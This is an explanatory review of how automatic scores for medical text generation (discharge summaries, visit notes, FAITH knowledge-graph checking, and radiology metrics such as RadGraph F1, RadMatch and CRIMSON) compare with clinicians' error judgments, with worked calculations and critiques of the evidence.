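Dua and colleagues, whose counts for generated discharge summaries appeared in the first section, ask the same two questions about the physicians' facts: do the notes support the fact, and does the other summary contain it? Together, the answers produce an "outcome map". This is the full map for Llama-3.3-70B, added up over all 200 hospital admissions, with the earlier counts in the last two rows:

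| Facts | Notes support them | No support found in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's facts that the generated summary contains | 2,091 | 516 |
| Physician's facts that it leaves out | 4,210 | 26,705 |
| Generated facts that the physician's summary contains | 3,240 | 946 |
| Generated facts that it does not contain | 3,574 | 2,657 |

The matches differ by direction (2,091 and 3,240, for example) because the model splits each summary separately and doesn't pair up the facts.

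The first two rows show how much the 27,221 unsupported facts from physicians affect a score. Ordinary recall counts them and gives the generator (2,091 + 516) / 33,522, or 8%. The generator included 2,091 of the 6,301 facts that it could have found in the notes, or 33%. This score is still poor, but it measures much more fairly how well the generator summarises.

Dua and colleagues then calculate the overlap between the summaries separately for each column:

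matches = average of the matches in the two directions

overlap = matches / (physician's facts + generated facts - matches)

For supported facts, the average number of matches is (2,091 + 3,240) / 2 = 2,665.5, so:

overlap = 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 - 2,665.5) = 0.26

For facts without support, the same calculation gives 0.02. The paper computes the overlap for each admission and then averages the results, which gives 0.255 and 0.030.

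The two overlaps are only weakly correlated across admissions (Spearman 0.22), so a summary that agrees with the physician on supported facts may do badly on unsupported ones. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words, correlated at 0.49 with the overlap for unsupported facts but only 0.10 with the overlap for supported facts. A developer who chooses a generator by ROUGE may therefore get one that happens to produce what physicians write from other sources, rather than one that summarizes the notes well.

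The map also shows trade-offs that a single score would hide. Med42, a model trained on medical text, included 2,700 of the physicians' supported facts, while Llama included 2,091. But Med42 also added more facts absent from the physicians' summaries, both supported (4,829 against 3,574) and unsupported (3,705 against 2,657).

### How reliable is the 18.8%?

The finding that the notes support 18.8% of physicians' facts depends on the language model's verdicts. Five clinicians each checked four of these verdicts and agreed with 19 of the 20. That is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from 76% to 99%.

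In a larger check, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed 797 facts and agreed with 89.9% of the "supported" verdicts and 86.0% of the "no support" verdicts. Most of the physicians' facts were judged "no support", so even a modest error rate in those verdicts could change the total considerably. If Claude were right in every disagreement, and the same rates held for the physicians' facts, the share with support would rise from 18.8% to about 28%, and most of the facts would still lack support.

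The supplied notes were also incomplete. For 86 of the 200 admissions, the notes were too long for the generator's input, so Dua and colleagues kept the earliest ones and dropped later ones, sometimes including those from the day of discharge. They also left out structured laboratory results and medication orders.

Among the 114 admissions with all their notes, the share with support was even lower, at 14.3%, so cutting notes short can't be the main reason for the low share in those patients. This is weaker evidence about the other 86, because the complete records were those short enough to include in full, and a short record supports fewer facts.

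### Is an unstated diagnosis a hallucination?

These results also depend on what counts as support. Dua and colleagues accept a clear paraphrase but not a statement that is merely plausible. Augnito Research's *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) tested how much such a choice matters for visit notes. The researchers generated notes from 100 anonymised physician-patient conversations, and a language model graded each note under two standards.

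The *literal* standard counted a statement as a hallucination unless the conversation stated it directly. The average hallucination rate was 35.2%.

The other standard also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician could reasonably draw. The judge received relevant entries from SNOMED CT, drug databases and a list of diagnosis codes, and looked for support across all parts of the visit. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

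The paper gives examples from the visit of a man with burning stomach pain who had taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months:

| Statement | What the conversation contains | Literal standard | With inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nausea without emesis" | Nausea but no vomiting | Hallucination | Supported |
| Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucination | Supported |
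| Has peptic ulcer disease | Typical symptoms and a test for bacteria that cause ulcers, but no named diagnosis | Hallucination | Supported |
| Consider a referral to a stomach specialist if symptoms persist | No mention of a referral | Hallucination | Supported |
| Allergic to sulfonamides, a group of drugs | Allergic to penicillin only | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The first two rows don't really involve inference. "Emesis" means vomiting, so a judge that calls the first statement a hallucination is wrong under any sensible standard. Part of the fall from 35% to 9% therefore comes from recognising synonyms. The second judge also had a longer prompt, more information and a different search procedure, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

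The similarity between 9.1% and 10.4% also does not show that the judge and the annotators objected to the same statements, because two readers can each reject a tenth of a note without rejecting any of the same sentences.

There are good reasons to allow inference. The "assessment" part of a visit note is supposed to contain a diagnosis, even if the physician never says it to the patient. The literal standard penalizes a note for including an unstated diagnosis, so a developer who trains a generator on that score could end up with notes that are faithful but useless. False alarms also waste physicians' time and lead them to ignore the checker.

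The case for the literal standard is that a note records what happened. Clinical guidelines may well support referring the man to a specialist, but his physician didn't propose it, so a note that includes the referral gives the next doctor a false account of the plan.

Inferences can also add details that the conversation doesn't support. In the same conversation, the man says he smoked for about fifteen years. The generated note records a "15 pack-year history", which is right only if he smoked a pack a day. The paper also accepts "alert, in no acute distress" on the grounds that his vital signs were normal, but the printed conversation contains no vital signs.

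A literal check makes sense for doses, allergies, examination findings and plans, where a plausible guess can do harm, but a diagnosis needs room for inference, provided the physician confirms it. A score could count inferred statements separately so readers can see how much of the note depends on them.

### FAITH: find a path through a knowledge graph

A patient's record usually can't confirm a general statement such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis" (permanently widened airways). *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* introduces FAITH, a method that checks such statements against the roughly 23 million relationships in the UMLS.

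FAITH works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** GPT-4o finds the medical entities in an answer and turns each claim into a triple, such as "dry cough, is a symptom of, bronchiectasis". Further prompts ask it to look for missed claims and question the ones it has found.
2. **Link.** The program looks up the UMLS identifier for each entity. If an entity has no match, FAITH marks the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.
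3. **Connect.** The program finds the shortest path of links between the two concepts. Searching every path would take too long in a graph of this size.
4. **Score.** A claim gets a high score if the path is short, avoids very general concepts and uses relations similar to the one in the claim.

The score for one claim is:

claim score = relation similarity / path cost

Relation similarity is the average cosine between the embedding of the claim's relation and those of the relations on the path. To get the path cost, the program adds up a cost for each link:

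cost of a link = generality penalty / co-occurrence

Co-occurrence measures how closely the link's relation is associated with the claim's relation in the graph. The generality penalty is 1 for the last link. For every other link, it is e^(100 × PageRank), using the PageRank of the concept the link leads to. PageRank measures how central a concept is in the graph. A path through "disease" is weak evidence because "disease" connects to almost everything.

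Suppose the relation similarity is 0.90 and every co-occurrence is 1. These values are invented:

| Path between the two concepts | Path cost | Claim score |
|---|---|---|
| A direct link | 1 | 0.90 |
| Through one obscure concept (PageRank near 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.45 |
| Through one very general concept (PageRank 0.01) | 2.72 + 1 = 3.72 | 0.24 |

The score for the whole answer is the average of its claims' scores. Scores range from -1 to 1, and a negative score is meant to indicate a contradiction.

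That sign depends on the relation embeddings. If a drug is *contraindicated* for a disease in the graph (patients with the disease shouldn't take it) but *indicated* in an answer, the path between the drug and the disease is as short as possible. Only a negative cosine between the embeddings of the two relations would make the score negative. Embeddings often place opposites close together, so a dangerous claim could get a positive score from the link that refutes it.

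### How well did FAITH do?

The researchers tested FAITH on five language models' answers to four sets of medical questions. Three sets, MedQA, MMLU and MS-AKT, are multiple choice, and the fourth, LiveQA, has open-ended questions. FAITH gave the five models clearly different average scores on every set, while metrics such as ROUGE-L and BERTScore often did not distinguish between them.

Its scores also changed little when an answer was reworded. Across ten paraphrases, they typically varied by 1.4% of their average, compared with 91% for BLEU. But the paraphrases kept all the medical terms, so this test didn't cover the hardest part of linking.

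Twenty British clinicians then rated answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official answer key to 16 of the MS-AKT questions. The Pearson correlation with the clinicians' ratings was 0.696 for FAITH and 0.081 for BLEU. With at most 48 answers, three per question, the 95% interval for FAITH is roughly 0.51 to 0.82. The clinicians rated the official answers highest and Llama's lowest, so part of the correlation may come from differences between the three sources rather than between answers from the same source.

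FAITH was less accurate at finding which claim was wrong. When clinicians rated an answer below the top score for factuality, they also marked its most incorrect claim. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of these answers, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest, which helps a reviewer only if the answer contains many more than five claims.

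The method also worked on another kind of text. For 345 generated summaries of clinical trials, its correlation with experts' judgments was 0.61.

### A missing path does not make a claim false

No knowledge graph covers all of medicine. A new drug may have no links yet, and an old one may lack a link to a rare side effect. Many true statements, such as "start with half the dose if the kidneys are failing", also don't fit into a triple. A missing link can mean that the claim is false or that nobody recorded it, and the graph alone doesn't show which.

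When a large graph lacks a fact, the program often finds a long path rather than no path. For example, if the direct link between a drug and its side effect is missing, the program may still connect them through "drug" and "disease". The true claim then gets a low score, just as an invented one might.

Leaving out unverifiable claims avoids some of these false alarms, but it can also hide hallucinations. Suppose an answer contains four correct claims and recommends a drug that doesn't exist. The invented name has no UMLS identifier, so FAITH drops that claim and scores only the other four, and the hallucination has no effect on the score. A checker should therefore report how many claims it dropped, along with the average for the rest.

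Written guidelines can be more specific than a graph, but automatic checks against them also produce many false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flagged instances found that fewer than half (284) were true hallucinations. Another 235 were errors by the checker, 50 were differences between sources, and 37 were mismatches between versions.

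Most of the 59 distinct hallucinations that experts confirmed were subtle. Of the 59, 42% involved a numerical threshold and 24% involved the strength or logic of a recommendation. A triple such as "drug treats disease" cannot record either kind of detail.

### True in general, wrong for this patient

The man with stomach pain also shows the limits of even a complete graph. His physician ordered a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes many ulcers. Amoxicillin is a standard treatment for it, so a graph would rightly give a high score to "amoxicillin treats *H. pylori* infection". But this patient is allergic to penicillin, and amoxicillin is a type of penicillin.

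A checker needs both the record and the graph to find this error, unless the record already contains a warning about it. The record lists the allergy, and the graph shows that amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin group.

Conversely, a note may correctly report a patient's unusual reaction that no graph lists. For statements about what happened to a patient, the record should take priority over general knowledge.

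### MedKGent: errors in an automatically built graph

Language models can fill gaps in a graph by reading the medical literature. In *MedKGent*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) processed 10,014,314 abstracts of papers published between 1975 and 2023. About a third yielded usable triples. After they merged duplicates and resolved conflicts, the graph had 156,275 entities and 2,971,384 triples.

An existing program first marks the genes, diseases, chemicals, genetic variants, species and cell lines in an abstract. A language model then reads the abstract 50 times and proposes relations between them. If a triple appears in 90% of the runs, its confidence is 0.9, and triples below 0.6 are dropped. When a later abstract yields the same triple, its confidence rises:

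new confidence = 1 - (1 - old confidence) × (1 - confidence from the new abstract)

With 0.7 and 0.9, this gives 1 - 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97. The number mostly shows how consistently the model extracts the triple and how often the literature repeats it. It isn't the probability that the triple is medically true. If the model misreads a common phrase the same way in several abstracts, confidence in the mistake also rises.

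Zhang and colleagues had two other language models check 83,438 of the triples against their source abstracts. GPT-4.1 judged 85.44% valid and DeepSeek-v3 88.10%, counting "likely correct" as valid. Two experts reviewed 2,767 triples, and each judged more than 86% valid. Roughly one triple in seven or eight therefore failed the check.

At that rate, the finished graph would contain between 350,000 and 430,000 invalid triples. The real number could be higher or lower, because the reviewers checked triples before the merging step. Resolving conflicts should remove some mistakes, but merging also combines many copies of a well-known fact into one, while a random misreading is more likely to be unique. For example, if nine correct extractions express three facts and a tenth is wrong, the error rate rises from 10% before merging to 25% after.

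A valid triple may still be medically false, because the reviewers judged whether the abstract supported it, and some published findings later turn out to be wrong.

A checker that looks for paths would make these errors more serious. If each link is valid 86% of the time and errors are independent, all the links are valid in 74% of two-link paths and 64% of three-link paths. A single false link can also create a shortcut between two unrelated concepts, and a program that picks the shortest path will choose it over the longer, correct route.

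In tests, this kind of damage to the UMLS made FAITH perform worse, whether a fifth of the concepts were deleted or false links were added at random. Random links probably harm the method less than a language model's errors, which tend to connect concepts that a reader would expect to be related.

MedKGent also keeps only one relation for each pair of entities. Some drugs that treat an irregular heartbeat can also cause one, but the graph can't store both "treats" and "causes" for the same drug and condition. If it keeps "treats", a correct warning that the drug can cause an irregular heartbeat will be compared with "treats".

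Zhang and colleagues present the graph as a resource for research, not as a substitute for clinical evidence. It helped language models answer exam questions, raising GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on one set from 59.9% to 68.3%. A model that answers a question can ignore a retrieved triple that makes no sense, but a scoring formula like FAITH's counts every link on the path as evidence.

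## Do the scores agree with clinicians?

Researchers validate a score by correlating it with clinicians' error counts for the same texts, usually using Kendall's tau. Most of the datasets below come from radiology and count clinically significant errors separately. All the tau values are signed so that higher means better agreement with clinicians.

The radiologists usually see only the candidate and reference reports, so they count differences from the reference. If the reference missed a fracture and the candidate reports it, they count the fracture as an error in the candidate.

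These datasets are small, so the uncertainty in tau matters. Researchers estimate it by *bootstrapping*. They draw patients from the dataset at random, allowing repeats, and recompute tau. They repeat this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

### ReXVal: real reports as candidates

*Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023) describes the data behind the best-known validation study. The team picked 50 chest X-ray studies at random from a Boston hospital's collection. For each reference report, a program searched the hospital's other reports for the one that scored highest on each of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert vector similarity and RadGraph F1. The four candidates for each reference were therefore written by radiologists about other patients, not by a report generator.

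Six radiologists, who did not know where the candidates came from, counted the errors in six categories:

- a false finding
- a missed finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier image that the reference doesn't make
- a missing comparison

In one case, the scores ranked different reports highest. The reference described low lung volumes, crowded blood vessels and airways, and collapsed tissue at the base of both lungs. The report that BERTScore ranked highest mentioned the low volumes and the collapse, while the one that RadGraph F1 ranked highest mentioned only the low volumes.

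On average, though, the reports selected using RadGraph F1 had only 0.43 false findings each, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.81 for BLEU. Those selected using CheXbert similarity had about twice as many wrong locations as those selected using BLEU (0.23 against 0.11), which makes sense because none of CheXbert's 14 labels records where a finding is.

### Which score came first?

The order depends on whose figures one uses. These are Kendall's tau values for all errors on the same 200 pairs:

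| Source of the figures | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's 2022 preprint | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.462 |
| *RadMatch*, 2026, citing earlier papers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The final version of the study appeared in the journal *Patterns* in August 2023. According to Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?*, the tested scores failed to reliably identify clinical errors. In their review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026) name RadGraph F1 as the single score closest to radiologists' judgment, whereas the study's preprint had put BERTScore first.

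The change probably means little, because the preprint's figures were much less certain than they looked. It gave BERTScore a 95% interval of 0.497 to 0.503, which is implausibly narrow for 50 studies. The width fits a common slip, which is to report the uncertainty in the *average* of the 1,000 bootstrap results instead of their spread. To undo that, one multiplies the half-width by the square root of 1,000:

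0.003 × 32 = about 0.10

BERTScore's interval would then run from about 0.40 to 0.60. RadGraph F1's published interval was slightly narrower, and the same correction gives about 0.38 to 0.54. *RadMatch* lists intervals of similar width for the same data. The intervals overlap so much that small differences in software or settings could easily have reversed the order. "RadGraph F1" can also refer to several formulas, and BLEU can use word sequences of different lengths.

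### RadCliQ: two versions of a combined score

Yu's team also built a combined score, RadCliQ, which predicts how many errors radiologists would count. The preprint's version used two scores, each standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

predicted errors = 1.642 - 0.559 × BLEU - 0.526 × RadGraph F1

A report with average scores should have about 1.64 errors. One that is a standard deviation better on both scores should have about 0.56 (1.642 - 0.559 - 0.526).

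The preprint left out BERTScore and CheXbert similarity because they had failed another check, in which the team scored five real report generators and a program that returned a random report from the collection. BLEU and RadGraph F1 ranked every generator above the random program, but BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not. So in the preprint, the score that agreed best with radiologists on retrieved reports did not reliably distinguish a generator's reports from random ones.

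Tran and colleagues describe a later RadCliQ that combines all four scores. *RadMatch* lists a tau of 0.61 for RadCliQ on ReXVal, compared with 0.522 in the preprint. The two additional scores may account for some of the increase. The preprint's 0.522 was only slightly above BERTScore's 0.500, even though the team had fitted the formula to the same 200 reports.

### Counting keystrokes in visit notes

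Even a score that uses no medical knowledge can agree well with clinicians on visit notes. Moramarco and colleagues, who had earlier asked doctors to count facts in summaries, published a larger study in 2022. Five clinicians listened to 57 mock consultations, wrote their own notes, corrected machine-written ones and marked the errors. The researchers then compared 18 automatic scores with the clinicians' judgments.

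One of the best scores was *edit distance*, the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It did at least as well as BERTScore.

Edit distance doesn't measure medical meaning. Changing "a pleural effusion" to "no pleural effusion" reverses the meaning in two edits, while replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" preserves it but takes many more. Edit distance may have done well because bad notes need a lot of rewriting, and most errors in real notes involve whole phrases rather than a single "no". Similarly, Ben Abacha and colleagues found that ROUGE tracked fact counts on long visit notes far better than MIST did.

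Given these results, a new medical score should at least beat simple ones such as edit distance on the same texts. The results don't show that edit distance is a good safety check.

### Weaker results on generated reports

Two newer datasets use candidates that models wrote from X-ray images. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* (Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 reference reports with one report from the M2Tr generator. Two radiologists agreed on the number of errors in ReXVal's six categories and in two more, for added and missing uncertainty. RadEvalExpert, which Xu and colleagues released with their RadEval software, has 624 candidates, one from each of three models for each of 208 studies.

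In September 2026, *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* compared many scores on both datasets. It included a deliberately crude baseline, the *finding count*, which is the total number of statements in the two reports, whether or not they agree.

Each cell below gives tau for all errors, then for clinically significant errors. The researchers ran RadFact and RadMatch on only 200 of the RadEvalExpert pairs, so the last column is the fair comparison for those two.

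| Score | Judge model | RadEvalX, 100 pairs | RadEvalExpert, 624 pairs | RadEvalExpert, subset of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | None | 0.107 / 0.000 | 0.034 / 0.039 | Not reported |
| RadGraph F1 | None | 0.227 / 0.129 | 0.014 / 0.026 | Not reported |
| Finding count | None | 0.288 / 0.123 | 0.261 / 0.209 | Not reported |
| RadCliQ | None | 0.375 / 0.277 | 0.143 / 0.134 | Not reported |
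| GREEN | GREEN's own model | 0.448 / 0.347 | 0.180 / 0.193 | Not reported |
| RadFact | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.477 / 0.398 | Not run | 0.151 / 0.186 |
| Jev, one question | Jev 1.13 | 0.573 / 0.346 | 0.398 / 0.352 | 0.322 / 0.259 |
| RadMatch | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.580 / 0.491 | Not run | 0.453 / 0.485 |

On RadEvalExpert, RadGraph F1 was practically unrelated to the number of errors. The 95% interval for its correlation with all errors runs from -0.062 to 0.081, well below the finding count's interval of 0.189 to 0.324. On RadEvalX the two intervals overlap heavily, so RadGraph F1 may be no worse than counting findings there.

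The choice of RadGraph F1 variant makes little difference. The table uses the "complete" version. For all errors, the simple and partial versions were within 0.01 of it on RadEvalX and about 0.01 lower on RadEvalExpert. RaTEScore, which allows for synonyms, reached only 0.290 on RadEvalX and 0.073 on RadEvalExpert.

Accuracy over the full list of CheXbert labels had a tau of -0.167 on RadEvalExpert, so reports with more errors tended to score higher. The tau was 0.172 when only five common conditions were included.

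Jev and RadMatch did much better. They were about equal for all errors on RadEvalX, but RadMatch scored higher for significant errors there and for both kinds on the subset of RadEvalExpert. This is useful evidence for RadMatch because it comes from a team testing a competing method. The team ran RadMatch at temperature 1, which had made its scores less stable, so the table may underrate it. *RadMatch* used the same Qwen judge at temperature 0 and reports 0.53 for significant errors on all 624 pairs.

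RadCliQ had an advantage on RadEvalX because Calamida and colleagues sampled the reports from groups with low, average and high RadCliQ scores. This guarantees a wide range of RadCliQ scores, which usually makes a correlation easier to detect.

The 100 pairs in the RadEvalX sample also contain only 78 different candidate texts, because M2Tr generated the same report for several patients.

### Are retrieved reports easier to score?

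RadGraph F1 should agree with clinicians more closely on ReXVal's candidate reports than on generated ones. Radiologists at the same hospital wrote the candidates, so they use much of the same vocabulary as the references, and a missing word is more likely to mean a missing fact.

The retrieved reports are also unusually close matches to the references. In the preprint, the reports that RadGraph F1 retrieved had an average RadGraph F1 of 0.677 across the hospital's test set, while the best of the five generators scored 0.110. Yu and colleagues warn that the dataset may not represent generated reports that differ greatly from the reference.

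Calamida and colleagues saw the same drop with their own score, a model they trained using RadGraph. On ReXVal, it agreed with radiologists more closely than RadCliQ did for most report pairs. On RadEvalX, they did not find a high correlation.

However, model-written candidates can't be the whole explanation. *RadMatch* gives results for two more datasets. RadPref has 100 chest X-ray references, each with one report generated by MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and another written by a GPT model. MetricEval-BodyCT has 100 CT references, each with three rewritten copies into which a language model inserted up to seven errors. The table shows tau for all errors:

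| Score | ReXVal | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| RadFact, mostly with GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| RadMatch with Gemma 4 31B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| One radiologist against another | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

RadGraph F1 did worse on RadPref's model-written reports than on ReXVal's retrieved ones, but its 0.44 on RadPref is still far above its 0.014 on RadEvalExpert. RadPref may be an easy test because its candidates come from two very different sources. If one source makes more errors, a score can get a fair correlation just by separating the two.

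The type of text doesn't explain ReXVal's high values either. ReXVal uses only impressions, the short conclusions of the reports, and in RadEvalExpert the scores agreed less with clinicians on impressions than on findings sections. GREEN's tau was 0.259 on findings and 0.068 on impressions. For the seven-question version of Jev, it was 0.426 on findings and 0.261 on impressions.

The two extra error categories in RadEvalX also have little effect on the correlations. Without them, GREEN's correlation with all errors falls from 0.448 to 0.442, and Jev's from 0.573 to 0.568.

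Tran and colleagues write that RadGraph F1 correlates strongly with radiologists' ratings (Pearson's r of about 0.72), but they give no source for the figure. A correlation that high is plausible for reports like ReXVal's, but it would be a mistake to expect it on RadEvalExpert.

### Longer reports contain more errors

The finding count correlates with error counts because longer reports offer more chances for mistakes. *RadOT-Eval* found the same effect on RadEvalX using only the length of the reference. A correlation of 0.26 with error counts may therefore show no ability to detect errors, and RadCliQ and GREEN both fell below that level across all 624 RadEvalExpert pairs. Jev's correlation exceeded that of the finding count by 0.137 on those pairs and by 0.285 on RadEvalX. Chance does not readily explain either difference, so Jev's judgments add something beyond report length.

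One way to reduce the effect of length is to compare only candidates for the same patient. The reference is then identical, although the candidates can still differ in length. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* uses this formula:

agreement = (pairs in the same order - pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tie adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. On RadEvalExpert, Jev reached 0.205 and the finding count 0.101. If there were no ties, 0.205 would mean that Jev scored the better of two reports higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So Jev is fairly good at identifying which patients' reports contain many errors, but much less reliable at choosing between two reports on the same patient.

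The comparison with RadMatch is also uncertain in this test. The 200-pair subset contains only 69 comparisons between candidates for the same patient. The seven-question version of Jev scored 0.246 on these and RadMatch scored 0.043, but the interval for the difference runs from -0.011 to 0.406. RadMatch gives whole-number error counts, so it probably produces more ties, which this formula treats as failures to choose.

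*RadMatch* reports a similar effect in its comparison with CRIMSON, the method that weights errors by severity. For significant errors on RadEvalExpert, RadMatch led by 0.27 when all reports were ranked together, but by 0.10 when only candidates for the same study were compared.

### A count or a ratio?

RadGraph F1 has another disadvantage in these tests, because it is a *ratio* and the radiologists' labels are *counts*. Suppose two candidates make these mistakes:

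| Candidate | Statements in each report | Wrong statements | F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short report | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Long report | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 2 |

The short report has a lower F1 score, while the long one has more errors. Either could reasonably be judged worse, but a test based on error counts rewards only ranking the long one as worse.

The Jev study calculated both a count and an F1 from the same judgments to measure how much the formula matters. On the RadEvalExpert subset, the seven-question version of Jev had a tau of 0.320 as a count and 0.111 as an F1. The tau of a freely available entailment model fell by almost the same amount, from 0.294 to 0.082. RadFact, which also reports an F1, had a tau of 0.151 on this subset, so part of the gap between it and RadMatch may come from the formula rather than from worse judgments.

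On RadEvalX, the formula made little difference for all errors combined, with Jev at 0.582 as a count and 0.561 as an F1. For significant errors, the F1 was higher, at 0.429 against 0.343 for the count. RadEvalExpert mixes long findings sections with short impressions, which may be why ignoring length does more harm there.

RadGraph F1's poor result may come partly from being a ratio. On the RadEvalExpert subset, switching from an F1 to a count raised tau by about 0.21 for both Jev and the entailment model. If RadGraph F1 gained as much, its tau would rise from 0.014 to roughly 0.22.

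| | RadEvalExpert | RadEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.014 | 0.227 |
| Jev, seven questions, as a count | 0.397 | 0.582 |
| Gap | 0.383 | 0.355 |
| Jev's gain from using a count | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Share of the gap | 55% | 6% |

The ratio could therefore explain about half of RadGraph F1's gap to Jev on RadEvalExpert, but almost none of it on RadEvalX. The RadEvalExpert estimate is rough, because the gain was measured on 200 pairs and the gap on all 624. It also assumes that RadGraph would benefit as much as Jev.

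Even then, RadGraph would be slightly below the finding count's 0.261. Much of the improvement would come from making the score depend on length again rather than from detecting more errors.

A direct test would be easy. For a single list of extracted items, such as the one in the complete variant, the number of unmatched items is:

unmatched items = (1 - F1) × (items in the candidate + items in the reference)

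In the earlier example with the effusion on the wrong side, the two graphs had ten entities in total and an entity F1 of 0.80, so two entities were unmatched. Anyone who has stored the extracted graphs could count the unmatched entities and check whether that number tracks radiologists' error counts better than F1 does.

The rules for choosing pairs also affect tau. RadEval's own scripts use only the studies in which a score varies between the three candidates, so each score is tested on a slightly different set of studies. *RadMatch* reports that this rule raises RadGraph F1's tau for significant errors from 0.01 to 0.12, which is still far below RadMatch's 0.47.

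### Does the hospital's writing style change the score?

A score can also vary with style, even when accuracy is the same. MetricEval-BodyCT is a hard test of this because the language model rewrote each patient's three candidates in one of about ten styles, such as terse or itemised, and varied the style between patients. A score that is highly sensitive to wording will therefore rank the patients partly by style. This may be the main reason that RadGraph F1 reached only 0.08 there and BERTScore 0.05.

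The candidates differed in accuracy. The number of errors the model planted correlated at 0.70 with the number the radiologists counted, about as well as two radiologists agreed with each other.

ReXamine-Global tests how well scores work across hospitals. It checks whether a score changes when a generated report is written in a style closer to the reference, and whether the score agrees with experts equally well at every hospital. Tests of seven established scores on 240 reports from six hospitals around the world found serious gaps in how well the scores carried over from one hospital to another.

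ReXVal can't be used to detect this problem because all its references and candidates come from one hospital. To find out whether a score works there, another hospital would need its own radiologists to count errors in a sample of its own reports.

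## Which errors stay hidden even when extraction is correct?

Even if the extractor makes no mistakes and the comparison recognises every synonym, a score can hide dangerous errors. The simplest cause is counting every fact equally.

Suppose a chest X-ray report has five findings: a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the heart and can kill within minutes), a moderate pleural effusion, a consolidation, a correctly placed feeding tube and age-related changes in the spine. One generated version omits the tension pneumothorax and another omits the spine changes. If everything else is right, both have a recall of 4/5, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, even though the first omission could kill the patient and the second would make no difference to their care.

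### CRIMSON: weight findings by urgency

Huang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *FineRadScore*, had a language model list the line-by-line corrections that would turn the candidate into the reference, and rate the severity of each. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, object that the model had no explicit guidelines from clinicians for those ratings. Their own method, CRIMSON, gives GPT-5.2 such guidelines, along with the patient's age and the reason for the scan if these are available. The model assigns each abnormal finding to one of four categories:

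| Category | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate effusion, consolidation |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | An extra rib in the neck, a correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related changes in the spine |

The weight of a finding can depend on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected at age 75 and gets a weight of 0, but at age 25 it may need follow-up and get a weight of 0.5.

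The score is:

score = (credit for matched findings - weight of false findings) / total weight of the reference findings

The five findings above have a total weight of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 2.25. The score is 1.25 / 2.25 = 0.56 for the candidate that omits the tension pneumothorax and 2.25 / 2.25 = 1 for the one that omits the spine changes.

A score of 0 means the report is worth no more than a standard normal report that a radiologist would have to edit. If false findings outweigh the credit by an amount A, the score becomes -A / (1 + A), which never reaches -1. A correct report on a normal X-ray scores 1, but adding an extra rib that isn't there lowers the score to -0.25 / 1.25 = -0.20.

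A matched finding with a wrong detail gets partial credit. Each significant mistake, such as the wrong side, adds 0.5 to an error total E:

credit = weight × weight / (weight + E)

An effusion on the wrong side earns 0.25 of a possible 0.50, while a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side earns 0.67 of a possible 1, so the more urgent finding keeps a larger share of its credit. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that the draft still directs a radiologist to the right abnormality. That is reasonable if a radiologist checks the image before anyone acts on the report, but not if someone uses the draft to decide where to insert a needle.

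### Do the weights improve agreement with radiologists?

Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on the four sets of 50 candidates in ReXVal. The table shows the range of Kendall's tau correlation with the number of clinically significant errors, with the sign chosen so that higher is better.

| Measure | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| CRIMSON score | 0.61 to 0.71 |
| CRIMSON's error count, without weights | 0.72 to 0.74 |
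| CRIMSON's error count, with weights | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| GREEN's error count | 0.71 to 0.80 |

The weights raised the average tau of the error count from 0.73 to 0.78, a modest gain given that each set has only 50 reports. The radiologists' totals counted every significant error once, so the result supports giving trivial errors less weight, but it can't show whether an urgent error should count twice as much as an actionable one.

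RadPref is a better test of the weights because three radiologists rated the overall quality of two candidates for each reference. *RadMatch* reports that differences in CRIMSON's score correlated with differences in those ratings, with a tau of 0.64. RadMatch's count of all errors, which weights every error equally, had the same tau, but CRIMSON had the higher Pearson correlation, at 0.82 against 0.76.

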